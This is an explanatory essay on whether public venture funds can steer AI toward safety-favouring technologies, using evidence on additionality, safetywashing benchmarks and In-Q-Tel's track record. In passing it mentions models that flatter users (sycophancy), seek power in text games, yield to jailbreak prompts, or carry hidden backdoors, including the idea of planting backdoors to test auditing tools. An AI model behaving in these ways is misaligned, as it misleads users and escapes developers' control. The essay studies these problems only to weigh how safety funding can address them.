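# Can state-backed venture investment steer AI toward safer technologies?

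## How public venture investment works and what steering would require

In state-backed venture investment, a state puts public money into young technology firms in return for shares or similar rights, either directly or through a fund it supports. Governments have mostly used it to create jobs, build up a local technology industry or get early access to products their own agencies need. A newer aim is to change which AI technologies get built. The stated targets of the UK's Sovereign AI fund include interpretability tools (methods for studying a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its outputs), formal verification (computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) and secure hardware (chips designed to enforce security properties or to prove what they are running). The hope is that such technologies are safety-differentiated, meaning that they reduce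 risk from AI more than they advance its dangerous capabilities.

### What a venture investor does

A start-up with an unproven product can rarely get a bank loan, because it has no steady revenue and little to pledge as security. A venture capital firm gives it cash in exchange for part ownership. The firm raises that cash from pension funds and other institutions, and pays them back through exits, when a company it partly owns is sold or listed on a stock market.

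The economist Josh Lerner, who has studied venture investors for decades and advised governments on copying them, describes their methods in *Government Incentives for Entrepreneurship* (2022). Venture investors fund only about 0.5 to 1 percent of the business plans they see, and they usually bring in other venture firms, partly for a second opinion. They take preferred shares, which pay out before the founders' shares if the company closes or returns money to its owners. The contract may also give them board seats, a veto over later fundraising and the power to replace the founder. They invest in instalments, called rounds, and a company that misses its technical or market milestones may not get another.

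Most of these investments fail, and the business model allows for it. Suppose a fund puts 10 into each of ten firms. Seven collapse, two return the original 10, and one returns 200. The fund has turned 100 into 220, almost all of it from one company. Investors like this therefore look for firms that could become enormous, and have little interest in a firm with a useful product but a small, reliable market.

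Funding start-ups in rounds limits the money lost on failures, provided that an early test reveals a lot for little money. Software often meets this condition. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that when early experiments became cheaper, investors gave small sums to more start-ups and abandoned more of them. The share of innovation in complex technologies, where first experiments cost more and reveal less, fell. A new secure processor needs a lot of capital and takes a long time to prove. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Data and Metrics for the DOD SBIR and STTR Programs* (2024), Lerner said that many "tough technologies" go unfunded for these two reasons.

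### Five ways for a state to pay

Governments that want a technology developed can buy shares, but they have other instruments, and much of the best evidence comes from those.

| Instrument | What the state gets for its money | Who chooses the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct equity | Shares, often with some say in the company | The public investor |
| Investment through private funds | A stake in the fund | Private fund managers |
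| Grant | Research, with no ownership of the firm | Officials or expert reviewers |
| Contracted research programme | Work toward a technical goal that officials set | Programme managers |
| Procurement | A product or service | The agency that will use it |

A government can invest through private funds and directly in companies at the same time. In *Creating a National DeepTech Capital Fund*, Jump, Kolarich and Shehata (2021) proposed that the US government put $300 million into 20 to 30 private venture funds, then invest another $300 million directly in the best companies those funds had found. They wanted to fill the gap between research grants and the first private rounds of roughly $1 million to $20 million.

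Israel's Yozma programme is the usual example of successful state investment through private funds. In 1992 the government set up a $100 million fund, when the country had only one active venture fund. Yozma typically supplied $8 million of a $20 million private fund. The private investors could buy out the state's share within five years at its original value plus interest of about 5 to 7 percent, so they kept most of the gain if the fund did well. Ten groups joined, and a decade later they managed $2.9 billion. But Yozma fixed a general shortage of venture investors, and AI has no such shortage. It also left the choice of companies to private managers. A state that wants a particular kind of AI technology would have to write that into the fund's mandate and rely on the managers being able to interpret it.

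In a contracted research programme, officials are closely involved in the work. According to *Cooperative Agreements*, from the US Energy Department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, the government has more control over technical implementation under a cooperative agreement than under an ordinary grant, and can help manage the project.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its energy counterpart, ARPA-E, come up often in this debate, but they mainly fund research and do not buy shares. Congress set up ARPA-E to closely resemble DARPA, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). ARPA-E's *Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy 2026* (2026), a notice for early-career researchers, offers awards of up to $500,000 and warns that many of the agency's high-risk projects will fail to progress. The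 two agencies' record is therefore only indirect evidence about public venture investment. It bears on whether officials can choose good technical directions and whether the results reach users, but it cannot settle whether a public shareholder can influence a company that also has to satisfy private shareholders and find an exit.

### Why private investors underfund safety

The economic case for public money starts with the fact that a company pays the full cost of making its AI system safer, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. One example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the developer doesn't pay for the harm to victims. Competition further weakens the incentive to make systems safer, since a developer that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

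Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, mathematically models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier first decides how much safety training to pay for, which benefits all its customers. Each customer then negotiates its access fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for sales. The supplier may invest too little because its fees recover only part of the value its training creates. The customers generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a firm with fewer costly accidents takes sales from its rivals. Underinvestment therefore need not occur throughout the market. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

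The incentive is probably weaker for catastrophic risks. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a developer that stopped its models from making up facts would win customers, so developers already spend on the problem. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such reward. Exploratory safety research also has high upfront costs, and rivals can use the results for free. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer respondents answered "much more" when the survey's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected area. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the survey measured researchers' opinions, not spending.

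The size of private AI spending does not rebut this argument. Caleb Watney, co-head of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told Congress that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI but naturally put less effort into understanding how models reach decisions than into commercial uses. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest*, Watney (2023) argued that public research money should shape the direction of the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes investment in capabilities as still outpacing safety efforts.

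In principle, a public investor can count benefits to third parties that a private one ignores, as Bai, Bernstein and colleagues note. But this supports public funding in general more than it supports buying shares. If most of a tool's benefits go to people who do not pay for it, the firm that sells it will earn little, and its shares will be worth little to any owner, public or private. Equity makes sense where paying customers exist, or soon will, and private investors have been slow to see them. Grants are better suited to research that anyone can copy.

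### Why officials may do no better

Lerner objects that governments are badly placed to do this work. Officials rarely get practice judging start-ups, and they follow fashion. By one count, 49 of the 50 US states launched major programmes to promote biotechnology, though only a handful had the scientific base and specialist lawyers to support an industry. Subsidies also attract people who are good at obtaining them, and politicians want money spent in their own districts.

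Lerner's main cautionary example is American clean energy. From 2009 the Department of Energy spent more than $34 billion in under four years on loan guarantees and grants, almost $2 billion more than all private venture investment in the field. It was unclear how the department chose recipients, and more than half of the clean-technology companies backed by New Enterprise Associates, a large venture firm, hired lobbyists. Several recipients went bankrupt, including Solyndra and A123 Systems. Lerner believes that private investors held back to see which companies would get public money. Clean technology fell from 14.9 percent of venture investment in 2009 to 1.5 percent in the first nine months of 2019.

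The lobbying and the bankruptcies are good evidence of bad selection. The collapse in private investment is harder to attribute to the government. By Lerner's own figures, independent venture investments in the sector returned minus 2.6 percent a year from 2008 to 2019, and investors who lose money tend to leave regardless of what the government does.

Lerner accepts a role for states, but recommends that they place the fund under an independent body, away from day-to-day politics, and require private investors to put up matching money, ideally at least half of the total.

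### Five questions for any fund

A public investor can move AI toward safer technology only if five conditions are met. Each case in the later sections is relevant to some of them.

1. Can the investor recognise a technology that favours safety?
2. Can it pick firms that are able to build that technology?
3. Do its money and advice speed those firms up?
4. Does it avoid displacing private money that would have come anyway?
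5. Do AI developers, chip buyers or public agencies adopt the result?

The second and fourth questions are in tension because an investor with good commercial judgment will tend to choose firms that private investors also want. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes from this that government "should not fund the best, most commercially appealing proposals it receives". Lerner's matching rule does the opposite, limiting public money to firms that some private investor already wants to fund. He concedes that the rule may direct very little public money to fields where private money is scarce. A safety technology that nobody has yet managed to sell could easily fall into such a field.

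### How much money is really added

Economists use the word additionality for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public money. For spending, the sum is

A = G − D + F

where A is added spending, G is public money, D is private money displaced and F is private money attracted. Displacement is also known as crowding out, and attraction as crowding in.

For example, a public fund might invest 100, displacing 60 that private investors would have put into the same firms and attracting 30 that others would not otherwise have invested. The additional investment is then A = 100 − 60 + 30 = 70. If half of that reaches technology that favours safety, the gain is 35, about a third of what the fund invested.

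The even split assumes that the public, displaced and attracted money all have the same mix of safety and other work. Suppose half of the public and attracted money goes to safety technology, but only a tenth of the displaced money would have gone there. The gain rises to 50 − 6 + 15 = 59. If all of the displaced money would have gone to safety technology, the gain falls to 50 − 60 + 15 = 5. A public fund therefore does the least good when it joins a round that private safety investors were about to fill. The money that does not go to safety technology also matters, because some of it may speed up dangerous capabilities.

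A state that buys into a fashionable sector may pay more for the same shares. Lerner reports that when the money flowing into venture funds doubles, valuations of otherwise identical deals rise by 7 to 21 percent, and that firms funded in such booms succeed no more often than others.

### Why funded firms look better than they should

A fund's accounts show G but not D or F, which depend on what would have happened without the fund. Promotional figures tend not to account for this. In a fact sheet on ARPA-E, AAU (2026), the association of leading American research universities, lists $4.21 billion of agency funding alongside nearly $15.2 billion of private follow-on investment, meaning private money that projects raised afterwards. The second number is not F, because strong teams raise money with or without a government award, and ARPA-E tries to choose strong teams.

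The selection effect is the advantage that comes from choosing better firms, and the treatment effect is the advantage that comes from the funding and the help that came with it. The economist Adam Jaffe separates the two with invented figures in *Performance Evaluation of Policies and Programmes* (Jaffe, 2013). In his example, funded firms increase sales by 20.8 on average and unfunded applicants by 12.5, an apparent effect of 8.3. But the funder had ranked all 30 applicants, and growth rises steadily with rank on both sides of the funding line, with a jump of only 3 at the line itself. That jump is the treatment effect, and the other 5.3 comes from choosing stronger applicants.

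This cut-off method works because the firms that barely won funding and those that barely missed it are nearly alike. But the result is most reliable for firms near the cut-off, and the strongest applicants may gain more or less from the money than those firms do.

When no ranking of applicants survives, researchers use rougher comparisons. They can compare funded firms with rejected applicants, which also sought the money, though the funder presumably had reasons to turn them down. They can also match each funded firm with an unfunded one of similar age, industry and location. Matching removes differences that appear in the data, but not those that only an investor who met the founders would have noticed.

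Better evidence requires planning. Jaffe (2002), in *Building Programme Evaluation into the Design of Public Research-Support Programmes*, recommended that funders award some grants by lottery, or at least record their rankings and share them with researchers. Grant programmes can do this fairly easily, but a venture fund that negotiates deals one at a time may never draw up a ranking. Studies of public shareholders therefore usually have to rely on comparisons with matched firms.

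Even a clean estimate of the treatment effect doesn't identify its cause. Private investors may treat a public investor's choice as evidence that a firm is good, which economists call a certification effect. A funded firm might then raise more money mainly because of the endorsement rather than the cash. A state that learned this could make smaller investments in more firms, as long as private investors kept trusting its judgement.

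## How to judge whether a technology favours safety over capability

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

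In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommended that approach to governments and research funders. They contrast risk-increasing technologies with three kinds that reduce risk. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology so that it does less harm. A defensive technology protects people from the dangerous technology without changing it. A substitute offers similar benefits at lower risk, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels. Under this scheme, a tool that removes a hidden backdoor from an AI model is a safety technology. Software with a proof that it lacks certain flaws is defensive, because it resists attacks by AI systems that the software's owner doesn't control.

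The order of development matters a great deal in AI because harmful and protective uses often draw on the same ability. Fist, Burga and Hwang point out in *Preparing for Launch* that a model able to find security flaws can help a defender patch them or an attacker break in. They estimate that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment (systems acting against their developers' intentions) accounts for about 2 percent of AI papers and roughly $100 million in spending a year. A single public fund could add noticeably to a field of that size.

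Steering of this kind requires a funder to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded only that both are "sometimes viable", and kept that wording in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

### The safetywashing test

Founders who want public money for safety have a reason to describe ordinary AI products as safety products. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains, and lists grant applications among the causes. The paper's test for safetywashing relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

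They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which stopped a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. Then they combined each model's 12 results into one capability score:

C = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₁₂B₁₂

Here B₁ to B₁₂ are the model's rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ are weights, the same for every model. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the weights that spread the models' scores out as far as possible. The resulting score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the others.

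Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, and compared the safety and capability rankings using the Spearman correlation. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. A value near 0 means that a model's place in one ranking is little help in predicting its place in the other. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers counted anything below 0.40 as low.

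| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (also used in supervision research) | 0.78 |
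| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | Avoids seeking power in text games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

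Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer can raise its score on them simply by training a larger model. This creates an additionality problem for a public fund, because commercial developers will probably deliver such improvements without public help. The benchmarks that correlated negatively with capability are more promising for a fund, because they measure problems that got worse as models became more capable.

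The correlations do not prove that capability made the models safer, because the companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on safety training. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The benchmark could measure something that has little to do with danger.

A small change in scoring can change whether a technology appears to favour safety or capability. Calibration, for example, is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 70 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds a penalty for being wrong, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. The more accurate model therefore looks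 better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure without that penalty had a correlation of 0.20.

### What researchers have found since 2024

The models in the 2024 study, such as Llama-3 70B, are now far behind the frontier, so the individual coefficients may differ for current models. Later work supports the warning about labels and raises further problems.

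In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with the same safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed only weakly on how the models ranked. BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to test bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. It is also often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and one part of BBQ, and criticised Google DeepMind for using that part as a safety metric.

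Benchmarks that pass the safetywashing test do not form a single measure of safety either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared the low-correlation benchmarks from the 2024 data with one another. Many were barely related, except for the three that test jailbreak resistance. A start-up could therefore improve its score on one benchmark and leave the rest unchanged.

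*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents resort to dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and general capability. This agrees with the 2024 finding that behaviour under temptation does not improve automatically with scale. But *PropensityBench* measured capability using the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena), which Ren and colleagues had examined as an alignment benchmark, and so as a measure of safety.

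The result can also depend on which models are tested. In the R-Judge test, a model judges whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models correctly recognised safe records with their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. An investor who looked only at the first nine would have dismissed the measure as another measure of capability. R-Judge's official score had a worse flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

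### A checklist for investors

Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks, whereas a fund has to judge products. They also left out transparency research, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. An investor can still adapt their method by measuring the same model's safety and capability before and after adding the product. Ren and colleagues found that researchers tend to drop voluntary rules like this once a benchmark becomes popular, but a fund could make the comparison a contractual condition of the next investment round.

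One way to read the results is to subtract the safety gain that ordinary progress would have brought:

E = ΔS − b × ΔC

The excess safety gain is E = ΔS − bΔC, where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in the capability score, and b is the safety gain that usually comes with one extra point of capability. Suppose a product adds 12 points of safety and 2 of capability. If b is 3, that capability gain would usually bring 6 points of safety, so E is 6. If safety usually falls by 1 point for each point of capability, b is −1 and E is 14. A positive E does not prove that total risk has fallen, since the added capability may cause harm that the safety score does not measure.

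An investor would therefore need answers to several questions:

1. Would larger models bring the same improvement without the product?
2. With the model held fixed, how much do safety and capability each change?
3. Who buys the product, and what do they use it for?
4. Could a buyer use it to build more dangerous systems?
5. What evidence would make the fund stop investing?

An interpretability tool can improve both safety and capability. *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), describes two safety benefits of interpretability research: more precise control over models and the detection of hidden backdoors. Developers, auditors and defence agencies would all gain from these. But engineers who can see why a model fails can also make it more capable, and scientists can use the tool to extract new knowledge. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation,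 has used interpretability methods to find biological mechanisms that its Evo 2 model had learned. To compare the tool's effects on safety and capability, a fund could have researchers plant backdoors in several models and count how many auditors find with and without the tool. It could then give the tool to a team trying to improve a model's general performance and measure how much faster the team works. Sales records would also help, because the tool's effect depends on whether its buyers are mainly auditors or teams training new models.

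In formal verification, a program called a verifier checks the proofs. Hospitals, power companies and their customers benefit if attackers find fewer flaws to exploit, and IFP wants the US government to harden critical software before AI systems become superhuman hackers. But because a verifier marks proofs right or wrong without human help, AI developers can also use it to train models that write better code. That is close to automating AI research, which the research organisation Forethought considers the most worrying AI capability in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. A fund could pay independent attackers to look for flaws in verified and ordinary versions of the same software, and ask the company selling the verifier what share of its revenue comes from AI developers who use the product for training. Any security gains would count for less if most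 of the revenue came from training.

The capability risk of a chip security feature is that it could lead to wider distribution of chips. Protecting a model from theft benefits its owner and anyone a thief might use it to harm. A chip that can prove its location helps governments enforce export controls. IFP argues that Nvidia and other chipmakers have stronger reasons to make chips faster than to make them hard to smuggle, so private investors may underfund these features. But IFP also expects location checks to let the United States keep selling advanced chips to allied and neutral countries. If sales rise as a result, more developers will have the computing power to train capable models. The evidence should include the results of attacks by independent experts with physical access to the chip, and figures for smuggled chips and total exports.

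### When safety makes a better product

Human-feedback training would have been hard to classify with any such checklist. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions. It also helped turn programs that continued text into assistants that people would pay to use, which gave companies more reason to build larger models.

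Ren and colleagues offer indirect evidence for this double effect. Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which reward answers that people prefer, correlated with capability, as people tend to prefer a cleverer assistant. But this correlation does not isolate the effect of the training. Some of the best models without chat training outscored many chat models on MT-Bench. A direct test would compare the same model before and after human-feedback training, both on refusing harmful requests and on useful work.

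The case also shows a problem with buying shares in safety start-ups. Customers pay most readily for products that make their own systems more useful, so the start-ups with the best commercial prospects may be the ones most likely to advance capabilities.

### Can anyone know the balance in advance?

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) doubts that investors can reliably sort technologies this way. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely by weakening the threat of Soviet retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side.

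Bostrom's 2002 list recommended the early development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), partly to help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. It also included surveillance. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as reducing risk, and expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Nielsen has also argued that some AI safety research has plausibly brought superintelligence closer.

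This objection applies especially to early investors. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a dilemma named after the historian David Collingridge. While a technology is young, people can still change it but cannot see its effects. Once the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, which makes it hard to change. Venture funds invest early, when they have the most influence but know the least about the effects.

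A fund can arguably do some good without measuring the exact balance between safety and capability, as long as it rejects clear failures. Forethought makes a similar point about rules for AI developers: the law forbids financial fraud even though nobody can list in advance every act that counts as fraud. A fund could turn down a company whose only safety evidence is a score that rises with model size, or whose safety gains disappear when the model is held fixed. It could also turn down a company that sells mainly to teams automating AI research. Nielsen accepts that it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology, such as aircraft safety engineering, favours safety or capability.

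This reply makes a persuasive case for screening but a weaker one for steering. Screening removes the worst proposals and leaves the fund with many whose balance of safety and capability is uncertain, including most interpretability tools and verifiers. Investing in rounds makes this uncertainty easier to manage, because the fund can check who is using the product, and for what, before each new payment. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people with different views. Late action can help too, since Sandbrink and colleagues found that their approach may still be useful after a harmful technology has spread widely.

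A fund's influence is limited even when its judgement is right. Forethought warns that outsiders may be able to adapt a permitted AI model into a prohibited one, and other products carry a similar risk. A minority shareholder may also be unable to stop a company from switching customers or selling itself to an AI developer that wants the technology for capability work.

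## In-Q-Tel, the US intelligence agencies' investor

In the late 1990s, senior officials at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) worried that its computing had fallen behind the private sector's. Much of the best software came from young Silicon Valley companies that had no interest in government contracts. According to *Washington Goes to Sand Hill Road* (Osama, 2008), a small group of CIA officials interviewed more than 100 executives and studied existing ways of buying technology, including DARPA's, but found none that met the agency's needs. In February 1999 the CIA created its own investor, a non-profit corporation later named In-Q-Tel.

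In-Q-Tel employs civilians and has its own board of trustees. Inside the CIA, a separate office called the In-Q-Tel Interface Center collects problems from agency staff and looks for people willing to try the solutions. The magazine Institutional Investor reported in December 2003 that In-Q-Tel's first annual budget was $30 million. By 2025 it was receiving about $100 million a year, according to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025). It now also works for the FBI, the National Security Agency and many other bodies. By April 2026 it had made more than 850 investments.

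### From an agency's problem to a trial

An investment usually starts with a need that the Interface Center has described. In-Q-Tel's specialists work out what sort of company could meet it, then search for candidates. They look into roughly 1,000 companies a year, partly by cold-calling firms they have read about.

In-Q-Tel's technical vetting is unusually thorough. One chief executive quoted by German said specialists with doctorates spent two or three months in his office and raised points that even his largest corporate clients had never brought up.

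If the company passes, In-Q-Tel normally invests alongside private venture firms and accepts the terms they have negotiated. It does not take control of the company, but it can send an observer to board meetings. In-Q-Tel's 2024 presentation gives typical sums of $250,000 to $500,000 for shares alone, and up to $3 million for an investment that includes paid development work. The ceiling for development agreements has since risen to $5 million (Rubinson, 2026, *IQT Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*).

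In a work programme, a company adapts its commercial product to an agency's needs. In-Q-Tel's *$1.5 Million Contract Funds Product Development and Investment in Convera* describes one such deal with Convera, a maker of search software. In-Q-Tel paid Convera $1,532,500 to improve its products and received warrants for 137,711 shares. Warrants are rights to buy shares later at a set price. *Venture Capital and Strategic Investment for Developing Government Mission Capabilities* (2014), a study by the US research organisation RAND, found that In-Q-Tel often takes warrants for shares worth 20 percent of the contract instead of paying cash for shares.

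Finally, agency staff try the adapted product in a pilot. In-Q-Tel pays for the prototype, but if the staff want to keep the product, the agency has to buy it from its own budget under its usual purchasing rules. A successful pilot can therefore still end without a sale.

A trial can also improve the product. Altaeros, one of In-Q-Tel's companies, made an unmanned blimp that carried a communications antenna. The blimp tore apart during a demonstration for an undisclosed government agency. According to German, the agency suggested a stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and the next version worked.

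### Why the work programme matters more than the shares

In-Q-Tel's shares give it information and some influence, but little power. In 2003 its stakes ranged from 3 to 20 percent, and it was the only investor in 16 percent of its deals. RAND found that In-Q-Tel typically cannot force a company to sell itself or go public.

A small shareholder can sometimes save a product. In 2003 the investors in Graviton, a San Diego company, put it up for sale when its wireless sensor for chemical and radiological hazards was only two-thirds finished. In-Q-Tel helped move the technology to a new company, Soflinx, which rehired the engineers. This kept an existing project going but did not give the company a new one.

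A work programme can steer what a start-up builds, because the contract specifies it. If the start-up only receives another $500,000 for shares, it will probably do more of what it already planned, since its other shareholders invested in that plan. For example, an interpretability start-up might earn most of its income by helping AI developers improve their models. Selling shares to a public investor would give it no particular reason to build a tool for detecting hidden backdoors, but the investor could pay it to build one and test it with government auditors.

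RAND built a mathematical model of this choice. A fund has a budget X. It invests a share d in the company's general research and spends the rest on contracts for government prototypes. Each dollar of research produces λ innovations on average. A share γ of them already suits the government, and adapting each of the others costs c. When the government is somewhat fussier than commercial customers about having a product made for it, the best split leaves just enough contract money to adapt every remaining innovation:

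(1 − d)X = c(1 − γ)λdX

which gives

d = 1 / (1 + (1 − γ)λc)

Suppose the budget is $2.5 million and each $200,000 of research produces one innovation. Half of the innovations already suit the government, and adapting each of the others costs $100,000. Then d is 0.8. The fund puts $2 million into research, which yields ten innovations, and spends the remaining $500,000 adapting the five that don't yet suit the government.

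In the model, contracts are only sometimes the best option. If commercial customers are at least as demanding as the government, the fund should put everything into general research. If the government is far more demanding, the company will pay for the adaptation to win the sale. Between these two cases, a fund that cares mainly about its financial return will not pay for adaptation, and a safety fund with a strict profit target could make the same choice. RAND did not test the model on real companies, and the model assumes that the fund has already chosen a good one.

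Lewis Branscomb, a former chief scientist at IBM, told Institutional Investor that agencies probably would not need shares if they promised to use a technology that worked. RAND's study suggests one reason to keep the shares, which is that an investor's board observer learns about all of a company's plans, while an ordinary government customer sees only its own contract. In-Q-Tel also tells agencies what it learns about companies it does not fund, so that the agencies know which technologies are coming.

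### Keyhole and Google Earth

Keyhole, a Californian company founded in 2001, made software that let users fly over a three-dimensional model of the Earth built from satellite and aerial images. Its first backer was Sony Broadband, according to InternetNews' *Google Unfolds 3D Mapping Acquisition*. In February 2003, In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million in Keyhole on behalf of the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which supplied maps and images to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

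In-Q-Tel (2003) announced the deal that June. A director at the mapping agency said his staff had begun using the software in the Pentagon to support troops in Iraq within two weeks of In-Q-Tel's involvement. Keyhole also agreed to make its system work better with government datasets and helped install a secure server for the agency.

Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and released Google Earth the following year. In-Q-Tel received Google shares in the deal and, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram, sold them for about $2.2 million, so it roughly recovered its investment.

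This is In-Q-Tel's best-known success and good evidence of fast adoption. An agency with a pressing need got a useful product in two weeks, which ordinary procurement would have struggled to match. That speed was possible because the main product already existed. Television networks were using it to show viewers Iraqi cities, and Keyhole was selling to property and insurance companies. In-Q-Tel probably contributed by getting the software to the agency sooner and adapting it to official data.

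Its effect on Keyhole's survival is harder to judge. Institutional Investor called the financing "last-minute" and wrote that officials would otherwise have had a less accurate picture of the war. That may be right, but officials might instead have bought a licence, or Keyhole might have found another investor. Records that could help settle the matter are secret. The CIA refused to hand over documents about Keyhole to a requester, who appealed in a 2015 letter (CIA, 2022).

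### What $40 of private money proves

In-Q-Tel has said that for every dollar it invests in a company, private venture firms usually invest about $40. This sounds like a measure of crowding in, but it only describes how the investment was divided. It would be the same in all three of these cases:

| Private investment without In-Q-Tel | Private money displaced (D) | Private money attracted (F) | Added investment (1 − D + F) |
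|---|---|---|---|
| $41 | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| $40 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| $30 | $0 | $10 | $11 |

In each case the company ends up with $1 from In-Q-Tel and $40 from private investors, so the ratio can't be used to distinguish the cases. In the first, In-Q-Tel only took the place of a private investor. In the third, its $1 brought in another $10.

A ratio like this also rises when private investors write bigger cheques for reasons of their own, even if In-Q-Tel has become no more persuasive. *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* (Smith, 2014) puts the 2014 figure at $11 of private money for each In-Q-Tel dollar. A $500,000 stake has a ratio of 11 if private firms put in $5.5 million, and 40 if they put in $20 million.

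Private investors sometimes fund a company before In-Q-Tel does. Peter Hadrovic, whose company sells a tiny radio that fits over a back tooth, told German that the device would not exist without In-Q-Tel's 2009 investment. But *Venture capitalism for spy games* (Coster, 2013) reports that Sonitus Medical, the start-up then developing it, had already raised $67 million from private investors, so In-Q-Tel cannot have attracted that money. Hadrovic could still be right about the military version, since a well-funded company may have no reason to build something for soldiers.

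There is some evidence of a certification effect. Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, a large venture firm, said his firm had noticed In-Q-Tel's early choices and invested in some of the same companies. He compared the vetting to an unpleasant medical examination worth enduring for the "stamp of approval". The founder of Oculis Labs, a small security company, told Coster that the investment reassured potential government customers. These accounts make it likely that F is sometimes above zero, but they do not show by how much, and General Catalyst might have found the same companies anyway.

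### What the evaluations could establish

In 2001 Business Executives for National Security, a non-profit group, convened an independent panel on In-Q-Tel. The panel's chairman wrote that many members were sceptical at first, unsure why a taxpayer-funded body should compete with private investors or whether the arrangement was legal. Osama reports that the panel concluded that the business model "makes sense" and that progress was impressive for a two-year-old venture. That was a reasonable verdict on the design, but few of In-Q-Tel's companies could have matured by then. Lerner made this point to Institutional Investor two years later, noting that start-ups typically take seven to ten years to mature.

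For *Government Venture Capital*, Belko (2004) interviewed managers at 13 companies in In-Q-Tel's portfolio. Some companies had not been looking for government customers, and others had suitable products but could not reach the right people in the intelligence agencies. The managers valued In-Q-Tel's technical approval, contacts and money. The interviews are useful evidence about how In-Q-Tel helps companies, and they fit the idea that access to users matters as much as money. But In-Q-Tel's staff helped arrange them, and companies that had received its money were unlikely to say it was useless. Belko also had no comparison group of similar companies without In-Q-Tel's backing.

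RAND's later study explains how the organisation works, but the researchers did not gather enough operating history to judge whether it had met its objectives. They did find that success depends on government employees translating the agencies' needs, since investment staff cannot know them all, and finding users for the results.

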